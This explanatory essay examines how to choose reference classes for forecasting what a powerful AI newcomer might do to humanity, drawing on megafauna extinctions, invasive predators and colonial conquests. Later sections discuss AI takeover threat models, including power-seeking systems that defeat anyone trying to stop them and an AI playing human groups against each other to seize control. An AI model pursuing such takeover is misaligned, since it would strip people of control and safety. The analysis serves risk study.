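# Choosing reference classes for forecasting how powerful newcomers treat incumbents

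## What is being forecast, and what a reference class is

Reference class forecasting is a way of predicting how something will turn out from similar past cases. A forecaster gathers those cases, works out how often each outcome occurred, and starts from those frequencies. Planners use the method to estimate what railways and bridges will cost. Other people have tried using it to predict how those already in place will fare when a more powerful party arrives.

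Past arrivals include humans spreading into lands full of large animals, predators carried to islands by ship, empires taking colonies, foreign soldiers taking over kingdoms, and migrants settling in countries richer than their own. The incumbents, meaning those already in place, died out in some of these cases and hardly suffered in others.

People go back to this record because they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be the next newcomer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, defined mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The dates had moved closer under every method reviewed. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines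 that beat humans at every task came forward 13 years, to 2047. Prediction markets and models of computing power pointed to the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within four years.

Whether AI should be compared to past arrivals depends on whether it becomes more than a set of tools. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, expects a flood of cheap cognitive labor, and compares it to the shift from gathering wild plants to growing them. Tools without goals could supply some of that labor, but Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, also expects a flood of new agents, which have goals of their own and act in the world to further them. Until now, people could add strategically important agents only by having children, so their number changed slowly and the new ones had much in common with the old. AI agents could multiply far faster, and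 nobody knows well what they value. If Grace is wrong about the agents and AI remains a set of tools, past inventions are a better comparison than past arrivals.

### The textbook team

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster assigns a new case. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. The standard illustration of both comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who in 1976 was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgment and decision making.

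*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a team that had been working for about a year on a curriculum for the Ministry of Education when Kahneman, a member, asked everyone to write down how many months the team still needed to finish a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30. Kahneman then asked a colleague who was an expert on curriculum development to recall other teams that had tried to build a curriculum where none existed, and to picture them at the same stage. About 40% of those teams had eventually given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten more years to finish. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, the expert rated it slightly below average.

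The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman adds that the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then and that nobody ever used the textbook. He also recalls that the expert's first estimate had been in line with everyone else's. The expert knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his estimate.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the first kind of forecast the inside view. The team reasoned about its own case, from the chapters it had written and how long they had taken. The outside view is a forecast from how similar cases turned out. The inside view went wrong here partly because the early chapters were easier than the later ones, and partly because nobody could have foreseen the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises that delayed the work. Each was improbable, but any team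 was likely to face something like them. Some writers use the two terms differently. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, lists a usage in which the outside view means taking account of what other reasoners have concluded.

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

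1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for a real comparison.
2. Establish how outcomes were distributed in that class, using credible data on enough cases.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For the textbook team, the reference class was other teams that had started a curriculum from scratch. The distribution of outcomes was that 40% failed and the rest took seven to ten years. The third step made the forecast slightly more pessimistic because the team was below average. Kahneman and Lovallo put the chance of failure at about 50%.

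The story illustrates the method well but is weak evidence for it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside-view forecast "surely a fluke", and claims only that a properly chosen class will show roughly where the answer lies. Flyvbjerg has more data. Forecasts of rail costs were off by 44.7% on average and forecasts of road costs by 20.4%, with no improvement over 70 years. Rail passenger numbers were 51.4% below forecast. These figures show how inaccurate ordinary forecasts are, but they don't quite show that reference classes do better, because none of the several hundred forecasts Flyvbjerg had reviewed used one. An experiment he cites comes closer to showing that. New college students expected on average to outperform 84% of their peers, but a second group, who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, rated themselves 20% lower.

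Flyvbjerg also concedes that an outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that the right class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar. Both difficulties apply to advanced AI. There is no record of human extinctions, so any base rate for one has to come from the extinction of something else.

### Four decisions behind every count

Textbook teams are fairly easy to count because people agree on what a team is and when it has finished. Counting past arrivals requires four decisions that are much less settled: who is a newcomer, what unit to count, what period to cover, and which outcome to score. The researcher Zach Freitas-Groff had to make all four when collecting reference classes for AGI, and that work shows how much they matter.

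The first choice is which species to count as newcomers. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* starts with humans, after whose arrival about half of all megafauna species (the largest land animals) went extinct. But humans are only one clever species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other great apes caused. Dividing by the eight living great ape species therefore gives an average of 6.25% per species. Dividing by roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%, even though the extinctions counted are the same.

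The wider classes have some merit. Humans come to mind first partly because so many animals vanished after they arrived, and a forecaster who chooses cases by their outcome (selection on the outcome) learns nothing from their base rate. Freitas-Groff also cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. Still, anyone who uses the 0.11% assumes that AGI resembles a human no more than it resembles a randomly chosen primate, which seems hard to believe of a system that people are building to match human abilities. Freitas-Groff thinks humans are probably the most useful case.

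The roles can also be swapped. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, the historian Dagomar Degroot (2026) considers whether exploiting increasingly capable machines echoes imperialism and colonialism, and uses the comparison to argue that people may owe something to AI. Humanity is the empire in this comparison, so someone who accepted it and wanted to forecast humanity's future would have to ask how the colonisers fared.

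The loss rate also depends on the unit counted. Megafauna lost 67% of their genera (groups of related species) but 50% of their species. There are four genera of great apes, so the average per genus is about 17%, nearly three times the figure per species. The gap can be far wider with human incumbents. Suppose an empire reaches ten peoples, nine with 1,000 members each and one with 991,000, and the nine small peoples die out. Then 90% of the peoples have gone extinct, but 0.9% of the individuals have died. Both figures are correct, and it isn't obvious which applies to humanity, which is one species made up of many peoples and billions of individuals.

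Inventions raise the same difficulty. No invention has yet caused human extinction, but a base rate of exactly zero would be overconfident. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard statistical correction that adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* dangerous inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1), which is about 4.5% for a list of ten inventions and about 0.6% for a list of eighty. Counting nuclear weapons as one invention therefore gives a higher estimate than counting every type of bomb separately, even though the history is the same.

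A forecast also needs a period. For species that are more capable than those around them, Freitas-Groff estimates an average extinction rate of 1.6% over the first ten years, 6.7% over fifty, and 8.9% over the newcomer's whole lifetime. These periods are adjusted for speed rather than measured in calendar years. The megafauna disappeared over some 36,000 years, and AGI would presumably act faster than Stone Age hunters, so Freitas-Groff uses estimates of computing power to convert years of AI activity into longer stretches of human activity. The resulting rates look historical but depend partly on a guess about AI. Some cases are also unfinished. Freitas-Groff's figure for mammals alive today, 15.9% extinct within a century, is itself a forecast.

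The last decision is which outcome to score, and surveys about AI often combine several outcomes in one question. One survey asked AI researchers for the probability of “human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species”. Kauk (2026) put the same question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The paper reports that the 1,321 researchers who had answered it gave a median of 5%, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Two researchers who both said 20% might have had different futures in mind, one in which everybody dies and one in which everybody lives on with no say in anything.

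Freitas-Groff estimates the risk of human extinction separately from the loss of control over resources. The average prior for human extinction by 2070 (the probability held before weighing evidence specific to the case) is between 0.03% and 4%, depending on the method of averaging. The average share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control is between 16% and 26%. A probability and a share can't be compared directly, but the history of powerful newcomers supports more worry about losing control of resources than about extinction.

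Two categories are too few for the range of human and animal cases. A scale of four outcomes covers them better:

- **Extinction:** no incumbents survive.
- **Mass death:** a large share of the incumbents die, but the group survives.
- **Loss of rule or property:** most incumbents live, but the newcomers take over their government, land or wealth.
- **Coexistence:** the incumbents keep their lives and most of what they ruled and owned.

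Many cases fit more than one description, since a people that loses most of its members usually loses its land too. Each case goes under the worst outcome it reached. Animals have no governments or legal property, so for them the third outcome means losing habitat and food, or depending on another species' decisions, as gorillas now depend on ours. The survey question covers extinction and severe, permanent forms of the third outcome. A disaster that killed half of humanity but left the rest to recover would apparently not count.

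### One arrival, several classes

Even someone who had settled all four decisions would still have to say which class AI belongs to. It fits several. It is a new and more capable agent among weaker ones, an invention that many people consider dangerous, a product that may have defects, and one more item on the list of things that people have said could end humanity. Freitas-Groff worked out a fifty-year rate of disaster for each:

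| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable or invasive species (share of other species lost) | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Dangerous inventions (chance of human extinction) | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products (share with a serious defect) | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far (chance of one killing everyone) | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
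| Other alleged threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons (chance of human extinction) | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The average in the top row is more than a thousand times the average in the bottom row. Some classes are weaker than others: a car recall is very different from a catastrophe, and Freitas-Groff gives the product figures little weight. But the two classes whose averages differ most are things that people feared would end the world and species that outclassed their neighbours, and it is not absurd to compare AI with either.

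The table leaves out human newcomers, though people also compare AI to them. *AI: Artificial Immigrants*, a second post by Grace (2026), describes advanced AI as immigration “as envisioned in the conservative nightmare”. New agents with unfamiliar values enter a society, work for very little, put locals out of work and gradually gain power, while half the population befriends them. Grace thinks AI will be more alien than any foreigner, cheaper and far more numerous. This compares AI to immigration as its opponents fear it, but a base rate would have to come from what immigrants have actually done to the countries that received them, which may be very different.

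The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no obvious way to choose among them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of an insurer who wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No past customer was identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her somehow. It can group them by age, weight or medical history, and each grouping gives a different death rate. The problem is worst when a case belongs to two classes and neither class contains the other. Humans are great apes and great apes are primates, so choosing among those classes only means deciding how broad a class to use. But arriving species are not a kind of dangerous invention, nor the reverse, and AI may be the only thing that belongs to both classes.

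An insurer can test its groupings against thousands of later customers, but advanced AI will arrive only once, so forecasters can't test their reference classes for it the same way. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects every major interpretation of probability. In debates about AI, the problem easily turns into what forecasters call reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's class with one that suits its own conclusion. In a 2023 interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman suggested looking at more than one class. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, “you need to do some more thinking.”

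## Animals that met humans or invasive species

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide. Several writers have warned that humans could end up in the gorillas' position. In a preview of the book *Superintelligence*, which Freitas-Groff quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that humans owe their dominance to a few abilities that other animals' brains lack. If machines surpassed human brains in general intelligence, they could become very powerful, and our fate would depend on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this "the gorilla problem". A profile in the NZ Herald quotes him as saying apes have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

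The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the argument's first step, because he thinks intelligence has many dimensions and it therefore makes little sense to call a machine smarter than a person. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* replies that by this standard humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees either, since chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory, even for strings of digits, but chimpanzees still survive only because people let them.

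The earlier case of chimpanzees and mice is a harder objection because it shows that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. Carlsmith (2021) raises this case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and adds that human control over other species is also limited, and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for that control. A single human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

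One way to reconcile the gorillas with the mice is to suppose that intelligence matters most at a threshold, perhaps the point where a species can build up knowledge over generations, which humans reached and chimpanzees didn't. An AI able to do everything people do would also have crossed it, so the mice are little reason for comfort. But people, unlike gorillas, have crossed it too, and could organise against a threat they understood. The gorilla argument works only if there is another threshold above ours, or a lead so large that it has the same effect. We can't tell from the history of apes whether either exists.

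Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how they build AI. He admits that this control may be too weak, but no animal in this class had anything like it. The closest case is people breeding dogs and cattle, but those animals are less capable than their breeders.

The argument also gives no probability. Gorillas are still alive, and on the four-outcome scale they fall under loss of rule or property. To find out how often incumbents fare worse, a forecaster has to look at the animals that met humans earlier.

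### The large animals

Only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more survived to the year 1000, a loss of 81%, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024). The extinct species include giant ground sloths, many relatives of the elephant and a giant marsupial. The last sabre-toothed cats disappeared in the same period. Very few mammals weighing between one and nine kilograms died out, and most plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates survived.

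The base rate for animals that met humans runs from 81% to nearly zero, depending on the animals' size. The 50% that Freitas-Groff uses is for megafauna species. Choosing megafauna as the incumbents again looks like selection on the outcome. In its defence, palaeobiologists usually draw the line for megafauna at 45 kilograms, so most adult humans would qualify. But size probably mattered because large animals breed slowly and carry a lot of meat. Humans also breed slowly, but nobody expects AI to hunt them for food.

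Losses also varied by region: they were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and tropical Asia, worse in northern Eurasia, worse still in the Americas, and almost total in Australasia. A common explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside human hunters and were wary of them, while Australian animals encountered them suddenly. If that is right, the base rate depends on how much experience incumbents have had with similar newcomers, and people may gain some from weaker AI systems before stronger ones arrive.

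Researchers still argue over how much of this was caused by humans and how much by the climate, which changed rapidly as the last ice age peaked and ended. Svenning and colleagues find little support for climate as the cause, because the extinctions came at very different times in different regions, and because the continents had kept a rich variety of large animals through many earlier climate changes over at least 30 million years. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) reached the same conclusion in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* by comparing losses country by country. The two conclusions aren't independent, because Svenning worked on both.

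*Destructive by nature?*, an essay on what the extinctions mean for today's environment, cites two other recent studies, one attributing the extinctions to the climate and the other to humans. It also notes that archaeologists have found few sites with megafauna remains, which makes it hard to tie particular extinctions to the arrival of hunters. The evidence that humans caused the extinctions seems stronger than the evidence that the climate did, but a rate of 50% is correct only if humans caused all of them. If the climate caused a fifth, the rate would be 40%.

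Counting extinct species also understates the harm to the species that survived. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* uses the genomes of 139 surviving species to estimate their past population sizes. Populations had fallen in 91% of the species, and larger species had declined the most. The paper estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92–95% over the past 50,000 years, and it too finds that the spread of humans explains the timing of the declines better than climate does. Many of the survivors therefore belong under mass death on the four-outcome scale, and the 50% does not mean an even chance of coming through unharmed.

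### From one newcomer to a base rate

All these animals met the same newcomer, so the record contains many incumbents but only one arrival of a species like ours. Freitas-Groff's 2023 report, which calls itself a rough, non-academic exercise and gives newly capable species more weight than any other class, tries to get around this with the averages over apes and primates described earlier. It calculates them for several groups of incumbents:

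| Incumbents | Share lost to humans | Average per great ape species | Average per primate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34.1% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals (projected over a century) | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The first average is (50% + 7 × 0%) / 8, where humans are one of eight apes and the other seven are assumed to have caused no extinctions. This amounts to a one-in-eight chance that AGI will treat us as humans treated the megafauna, and a seven-in-eight chance that it will cause no extinctions. Dividing by 450 instead lowers the chance of human-like treatment to 0.22%, while someone who put that chance at one in two would get an average of 25%. The result therefore depends mostly on how closely AGI is judged to resemble humans, and the number of living apes is an odd basis for that judgement.

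Freitas-Groff does give reasons for it. Primates, especially great apes, have large frontal lobes, and people often cite them as tool users. The two counts also roughly match the number of species whose brains are at least as large for their bodies as a gorilla's or a whale's. As for the zeros, new species hardly ever wipe out old ones. The normal rate of extinction from all causes is 100 to 1,000 times lower than today's. This is good evidence that an ordinary new species is harmless, but it is little help in judging whether AGI would be an ordinary one.

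The zeros are also less reliable than they look. Freitas-Groff counts only living species, to leave out very short-lived ones, but this also excludes every extinct relative of humans. Svenning and colleagues report emerging evidence that some of those relatives had begun to drive large animals extinct before *Homo sapiens* did. If so, the class is missing the members that were most like us and also the most destructive. Newcomers can also do great damage without being intelligent. Cyanobacteria may have set off a global freeze, and burrowing worms may have caused a mass extinction of early animals. Freitas-Groff mentions both cases but includes neither in the averages.

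Someone unsure whether AGI will have whatever made humans so destructive could defend dividing by eight as a rough hedge, but dividing by 450 is much harder to defend.

Freitas-Groff applies the same method to the share of other species' resources that a newcomer takes. For humans, the answer depends heavily on the measure. People use about half of the world's land but only 15% of its total surface, including oceans. Humans and their domesticated animals make up 4% of all animal biomass and 0.016% of all living matter. Wildlife populations have shrunk by an average of 69% since 1970. Some of these are poor measures of control. A forest can weigh far more than the loggers who decide whether to cut it down, and a population can shrink because of pollution that benefits nobody. Land use comes closest to measuring control, because a wheat field excludes most of what lived there before.

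Freitas-Groff divides some of these shares among apes and primates, weights the results, and estimates that a newly capable species eventually controls 12% of resources on average. An estimate based on humans alone would be far higher, because humans would end up using all land if present trends continued.

Freitas-Groff then converts both sets of figures to AI's pace, using two measures of time. The first assumes that AI moves no faster than a biological species, which makes its expected effect roughly zero over ten or even fifty years. The second measures time by computation. Freitas-Groff estimates how many computations all human brains had performed by the time the megafauna were gone, then uses a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate how likely AI is to match that number. The probability is 24.7% within ten years and effectively 100% within fifty. On this measure, a 50%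 loss of species becomes about 12% over the first ten years and stays at 50% over fifty. For resources, Freitas-Groff weights the two measures equally in the fifty-year figure, which halves the eventual 12% to 6%.

The second clock, which measures time by the amount of thinking done, is doubtful. To wipe out the mammoths, humans had to walk to new continents, raise children and hunt, and thinking faster would have sped up only some of that. An AI would also have to wait for factories, experiments and people. Freitas-Groff accepts that AI may take real time to change the world, and keeps the slow clock for that reason. But averaging a result of zero from one clock with a result at the opposite extreme from the other gives a middle number that neither clock supports.

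### Neanderthals

Mammoths are only distantly comparable to people. Neanderthals were close relatives of *Homo sapiens* who made tools, used fire and hunted many of the same animals. The two groups probably competed for the same niche, which people and mammoths never did. Companies are building AI to do the work that people do, so Neanderthals may be the closer match.

Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading through Europe. Researchers have proposed competition, climate, disease and the Neanderthals' small numbers as causes, but haven't agreed on a single explanation. The two groups also had children together, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry roughly 1–2% Neanderthal DNA, so some Neanderthals have living descendants. Someone who counts a species as extinct only if it died off, and not if a larger population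 absorbed it, would need to know how much of each happened.

The denominator is also hard to settle. One rough count puts the number of species in the genus *Homo* at about 18. If *Homo sapiens* drove only the Neanderthals extinct, the rate is one in 18, or 5.6%, which is close to the great ape average. But most of those species died out before *Homo sapiens* left Africa, and species that never met *Homo sapiens* don't belong in the count. At least four other kinds of human were still alive around that time: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans of Asia, and two small-bodied species on the islands of Flores and Luzon. All four are now extinct, so the rate among them is 25% if *Homo sapiens* was responsible for one extinction and 100% if it was responsible for all four.

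Freitas-Groff's report gives no such rate, which seems wise with four cases and no settled cause. It does use how long Neanderthals lasted to estimate the natural risk of human extinction, at about one in 200,000 a year. That estimate makes sense only if Neanderthals died out from natural causes, so nobody can use it and also count them as driven extinct by humans. At most, this class gives a reason for unease, because every other kind of human that was around when ours spread has disappeared, and we don't know why.

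### Invasive species

The record of invasive species includes thousands of separate arrivals, which the human record lacks. The standard survey is *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES. It reports that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions and were the only known cause of 16%.

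The 60% is the share of extinctions that involved an invader, not the chance that an invader causes an extinction. Estimating that chance requires counting the species that arrived. Roy and colleagues count more than 37,000 species that people have carried to new regions and that have established themselves there. Studies have documented harm from over 3,500 of them, or about 9%. At least 218, or 0.6%, have caused a local extinction, meaning that a native species vanished from an area but may survive elsewhere.

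The 0.6% is a rough estimate. The true share is probably higher, because nobody has studied most of the 37,000 species and some have not yet had their full effect. But the total leaves out every species that arrived and died out, and including those would lower the share. The total also counts each species once, however many places it has reached, so the black rat counts as one newcomer even though it has reached a great many islands.

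Predators do far more damage than this average suggests. *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) links invasive mammals such as cats, rats and dogs to 142 extinctions (87 birds, 45 mammals and 10 reptiles), or 58% of modern extinctions in those groups. The same predators endanger another 596 species. Like the 60%, the 58% is a share of extinctions, so it doesn't measure the risk per arrival.

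Even as shares of extinctions, these figures are uncertain. *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions* points out that Doherty and colleagues acknowledged relying largely on their own qualitative reading of observational studies. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* gives lower shares from another list, on which invaders were one cause of 261 of 782 animal extinctions (about a third) and 39 of 153 plant extinctions (about a quarter).

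Islands that received different numbers of predator species provide better evidence on the risk per arrival. *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands* (Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues, 2004) compared 220 islands. A bird species was more likely to have died out on an island where more species of predatory mammal had become established after European colonisation. The effect was stronger for birds found nowhere else. This is a correlation, and islands with more predators may also have had more settlers, farms and guns. From the study's data, Freitas-Groff estimates that each new predator species raised a bird species' chance of extinction by 0.58 percentage points, while each new plant-eating mammal species did not raise it.

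The risk that a particular incumbent dies out is lower than the risk that at least one of several does. Suppose a predator reaches an island with fifty bird species, each with an independent 0.58% chance of extinction. The chance that at least one dies out is then about 25%. That figure matters to a conservationist responsible for the whole island, but humanity is in the position of a single species, so the 0.58% is the closer comparison for us.

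The rate is still for one kind of predator, and AI may arrive as more than one newcomer. If ten kinds of predator land, the same arithmetic gives each bird species a risk of nearly 6%. Forecasters would have to decide whether to count AI as one arrival, one per company or one per model, and they can't determine that from the record of invasions.

Blackburn and colleagues also found that the share of birds now under threat was unrelated to the number of predators. They suggest that the most vulnerable species had already died out. A rate based on recent decades would therefore understate how dangerous these predators were when they first arrived.

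### The tens rule

The tens rule, a rule of thumb in ecology that Mark Williamson and a colleague proposed in 1986, holds that about one in ten introduced species establishes itself and about one in ten of those becomes invasive, or about one in a hundred overall. The rule has done badly in later tests, which makes it less reliable as a quick base rate for newcomers in general.

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, tracked all the freshwater fish, mammal and bird species that people had carried between the two continents. About half established themselves, and about half of those spread, or one in four overall. Jeschke, in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that 79% of introduced mammal species worldwide established themselves and 63% of those became invasive, compared with 50% and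 34% for birds. Overall, about 50% of introduced mammal species and 17% of introduced bird species became invasive, while the tens rule predicts 1%.

The rule fits plants somewhat better. Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley tested the second step on more than 12,000 plant species. *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from NE CASC, the US research centre they worked with, proposes a "twenties rule" instead. On average, between 17% and 25% of established plants become harmful, but the rate is as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some mainlands. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* reports that Jeschke and another colleague have suggested 25% for plants and invertebrates.

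Some of the disagreement comes from how long after introduction people count. In *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, Schmidt and Drake (2011) looked at 7,866 kinds of ornamental plants that gardeners had grown in Hawaii since 1840. Only 5.3% had gone wild, but among the 815 that had been there for more than 80 years, 31% had. The early arrivals may have been hardier, but part of the difference is probably just time. A newcomer that has done no harm after ten years may still do harm later, and the same is true of AI despite its good record so far.

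These studies also define "invasive" differently. Jeschke and Strayer use it for species that have spread, and Pfadenhauer and Bradley use it for species that do harm. Neither definition requires a species to drive others extinct. AI has already spread, and its establishment is hardly in doubt because companies are spending heavily to make sure it stays. A forecaster who applied the tens rule to AI would be estimating the chance of establishment and spread, which have mostly happened, and would learn nothing about how people fare afterwards.

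### Islands and continents

About 90% of the global extinctions that Roy and colleagues attribute mainly to invaders happened on islands. The brown tree snake wiped out the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, and black rats alone wiped out two species of rice rat in the Galápagos. The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction* notes that these predators threaten comparatively few species on the mainlands of Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas. Australia, which was isolated for a very long time, is the exception among the continents.

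Invading mammals and birds seem to do about as well on continents as on islands, but native species survive them more often on continents. Jeschke found no significant relationship between the success of introduced birds and mammals and the size of the land they reached. Jeschke et al. (2012) reviewed the wider literature and put the idea that islands are easier to invade among the less well-supported hypotheses. According to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, the most vulnerable island species have little experience of mammalian predators or plant-eaters, and nowhere to escape to.

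Humanity has some features of both island and mainland species. Like the most common mainland animals, we number in the billions and live on every continent, so a local disaster can't wipe us out. But we have never met anything that could outthink us, and if AI spreads over the whole planet, we will have nowhere to retreat to. Whether to use the island extinction rate or the far lower continental one depends on which of these features matters more. Numbers and range probably matter a lot, since an invader that kills nearly all of a widespread species still leaves survivors, but they would not protect us from a newcomer able to hunt the survivors down.

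The same invader can affect similar places differently. The sea walnut, a kind of comb jelly, helped cause the Black Sea's anchovy population to collapse by eating so much of the anchovies' food, but it had no such effect in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. Roy and colleagues say that ecologists don't have a good understanding of what makes the worst invasions so bad. That is a reason to treat any average over invasions as very rough, even before applying it to something that isn't an animal.

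### What killed the animals

The case for using this class depends on whether AI could harm people in the ways that newcomers harmed animals. Newcomers ate many of the animals. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that foreign predators are far more likely than foreign competitors to drive native species extinct. Humans are an extreme case. *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences* finds that people hunt, fish or collect about 15,000 vertebrate species, more than a third of the total, and that they take almost as many species for pets, medicine and other uses as for food. Some invaders also brought diseases that were new to the native species.

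AI does not need to hunt people for food and does not carry diseases, though a hostile system might create pathogens. The remaining threats are competition and habitat loss, which often shrink a population without wiping it out, as has happened to gorillas. This would make human extinction less likely, and mass death or the loss of land and wealth more likely.

Freitas-Groff sets this objection aside because predation, disease and over-harvesting are all cases of a species using an ecosystem "without regard to neighboring species". An AI that took resources without regard to people would be doing the same. This reply is fair for habitat loss, since covering farmland with data centres and power plants is much like clearing a forest to farm it. It works less well for predation, because a hunter who wants meat seeks out the animals, including the last few, while a farmer mostly leaves alone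 whatever lives on land that isn't worth clearing.

The figures for rats and cats would be too low, however, if AI systems became hostile in the way Carlsmith describes. He worries about systems that seek power and actively try to defeat anyone who wants to stop them, and contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Invasive species are more like the contamination. The rats in the Galápagos had no plan to get rid of the natives. Invasive animals breed and eat, and they don't notice when people are planning to poison them.

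None of these incumbents could bargain, either. A flycatcher had nothing to offer the snake and no way to make an offer. Laws now protect some animals, but people wrote those laws and can repeal them. Recoveries have also depended on people. European bison have increased by more than 16,000% since the early 1960s, part of a wider recovery of large animals in Europe that Svenning and colleagues attribute to greater tolerance among people. People have also helped island wildlife by removing invaders. Roy and colleagues report that 88% of removal attempts on 998 islands over the past century succeeded.

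People facing AI could not expect such a rescuer unless some AI systems took their side. But they can see AI coming, talk to it, and write contracts and laws before it becomes stronger than they are. Weaker parties have sometimes kept their position by trading with stronger ones, an option no animal in this class had.

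## Peoples who met colonising powers

Unlike flycatchers, the peoples whom European empires reached could bargain. They signed treaties, bought guns and played rival groups of Europeans off against each other, but most still came under foreign rule. Their fates then ranged from the near-destruction of the Tasmanians to population growth in British India. A forecaster using this class therefore needs to estimate separately how often the newcomers gained control and how they treated people once they had it. Writers on AI have argued mostly about the first question, and mostly about a few Spanish and Portuguese expeditions in the early 1500s.

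### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force can quickly take over a much larger society without an overwhelming advantage. He was answering people who thought that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had over 200,000. Cortés talked his way into the city, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When the governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and absorbed the survivors. He suffered heavy losses when the Aztecs drove him out in the summer of 1520, but he returned the next May with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000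 native allies, and won.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532, during an epidemic and a civil war. He seized the emperor, gave orders through him for months, killed him, and then took the capital with the help of some Inca generals. One of his puppet rulers later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spanish did not gain full control until 1572.

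The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He captured Goa and Malacca against much larger forces, but he failed to take Aden in 1513 and didn't secure Hormuz until 1515, so Kokotajlo is generous in saying that he had completed the plan by 1513.

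Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain these victories. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spanish also relied on skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. They had already conquered other peoples, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, whom the Incas had never heard of. An AI with a similar advantage might win without any new physical technology, perhaps by advising one group of humans against another and ending up in charge of both.

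### How much disease explains

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, objected that disease was the main reason the conquistadors won. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir, which started the civil war, and in Mexico it wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Barnett also pointed to Africa, most of which Europeans could not conquer until the late nineteenth century, although he thought many African societies were no better equipped than the Aztecs. Unlike Native Americans, Africans had immunity to Old World diseases. If that explains the difference, the conquistadors' victories are a warning about engineered pandemics and have little to do with small advantages in strategy.

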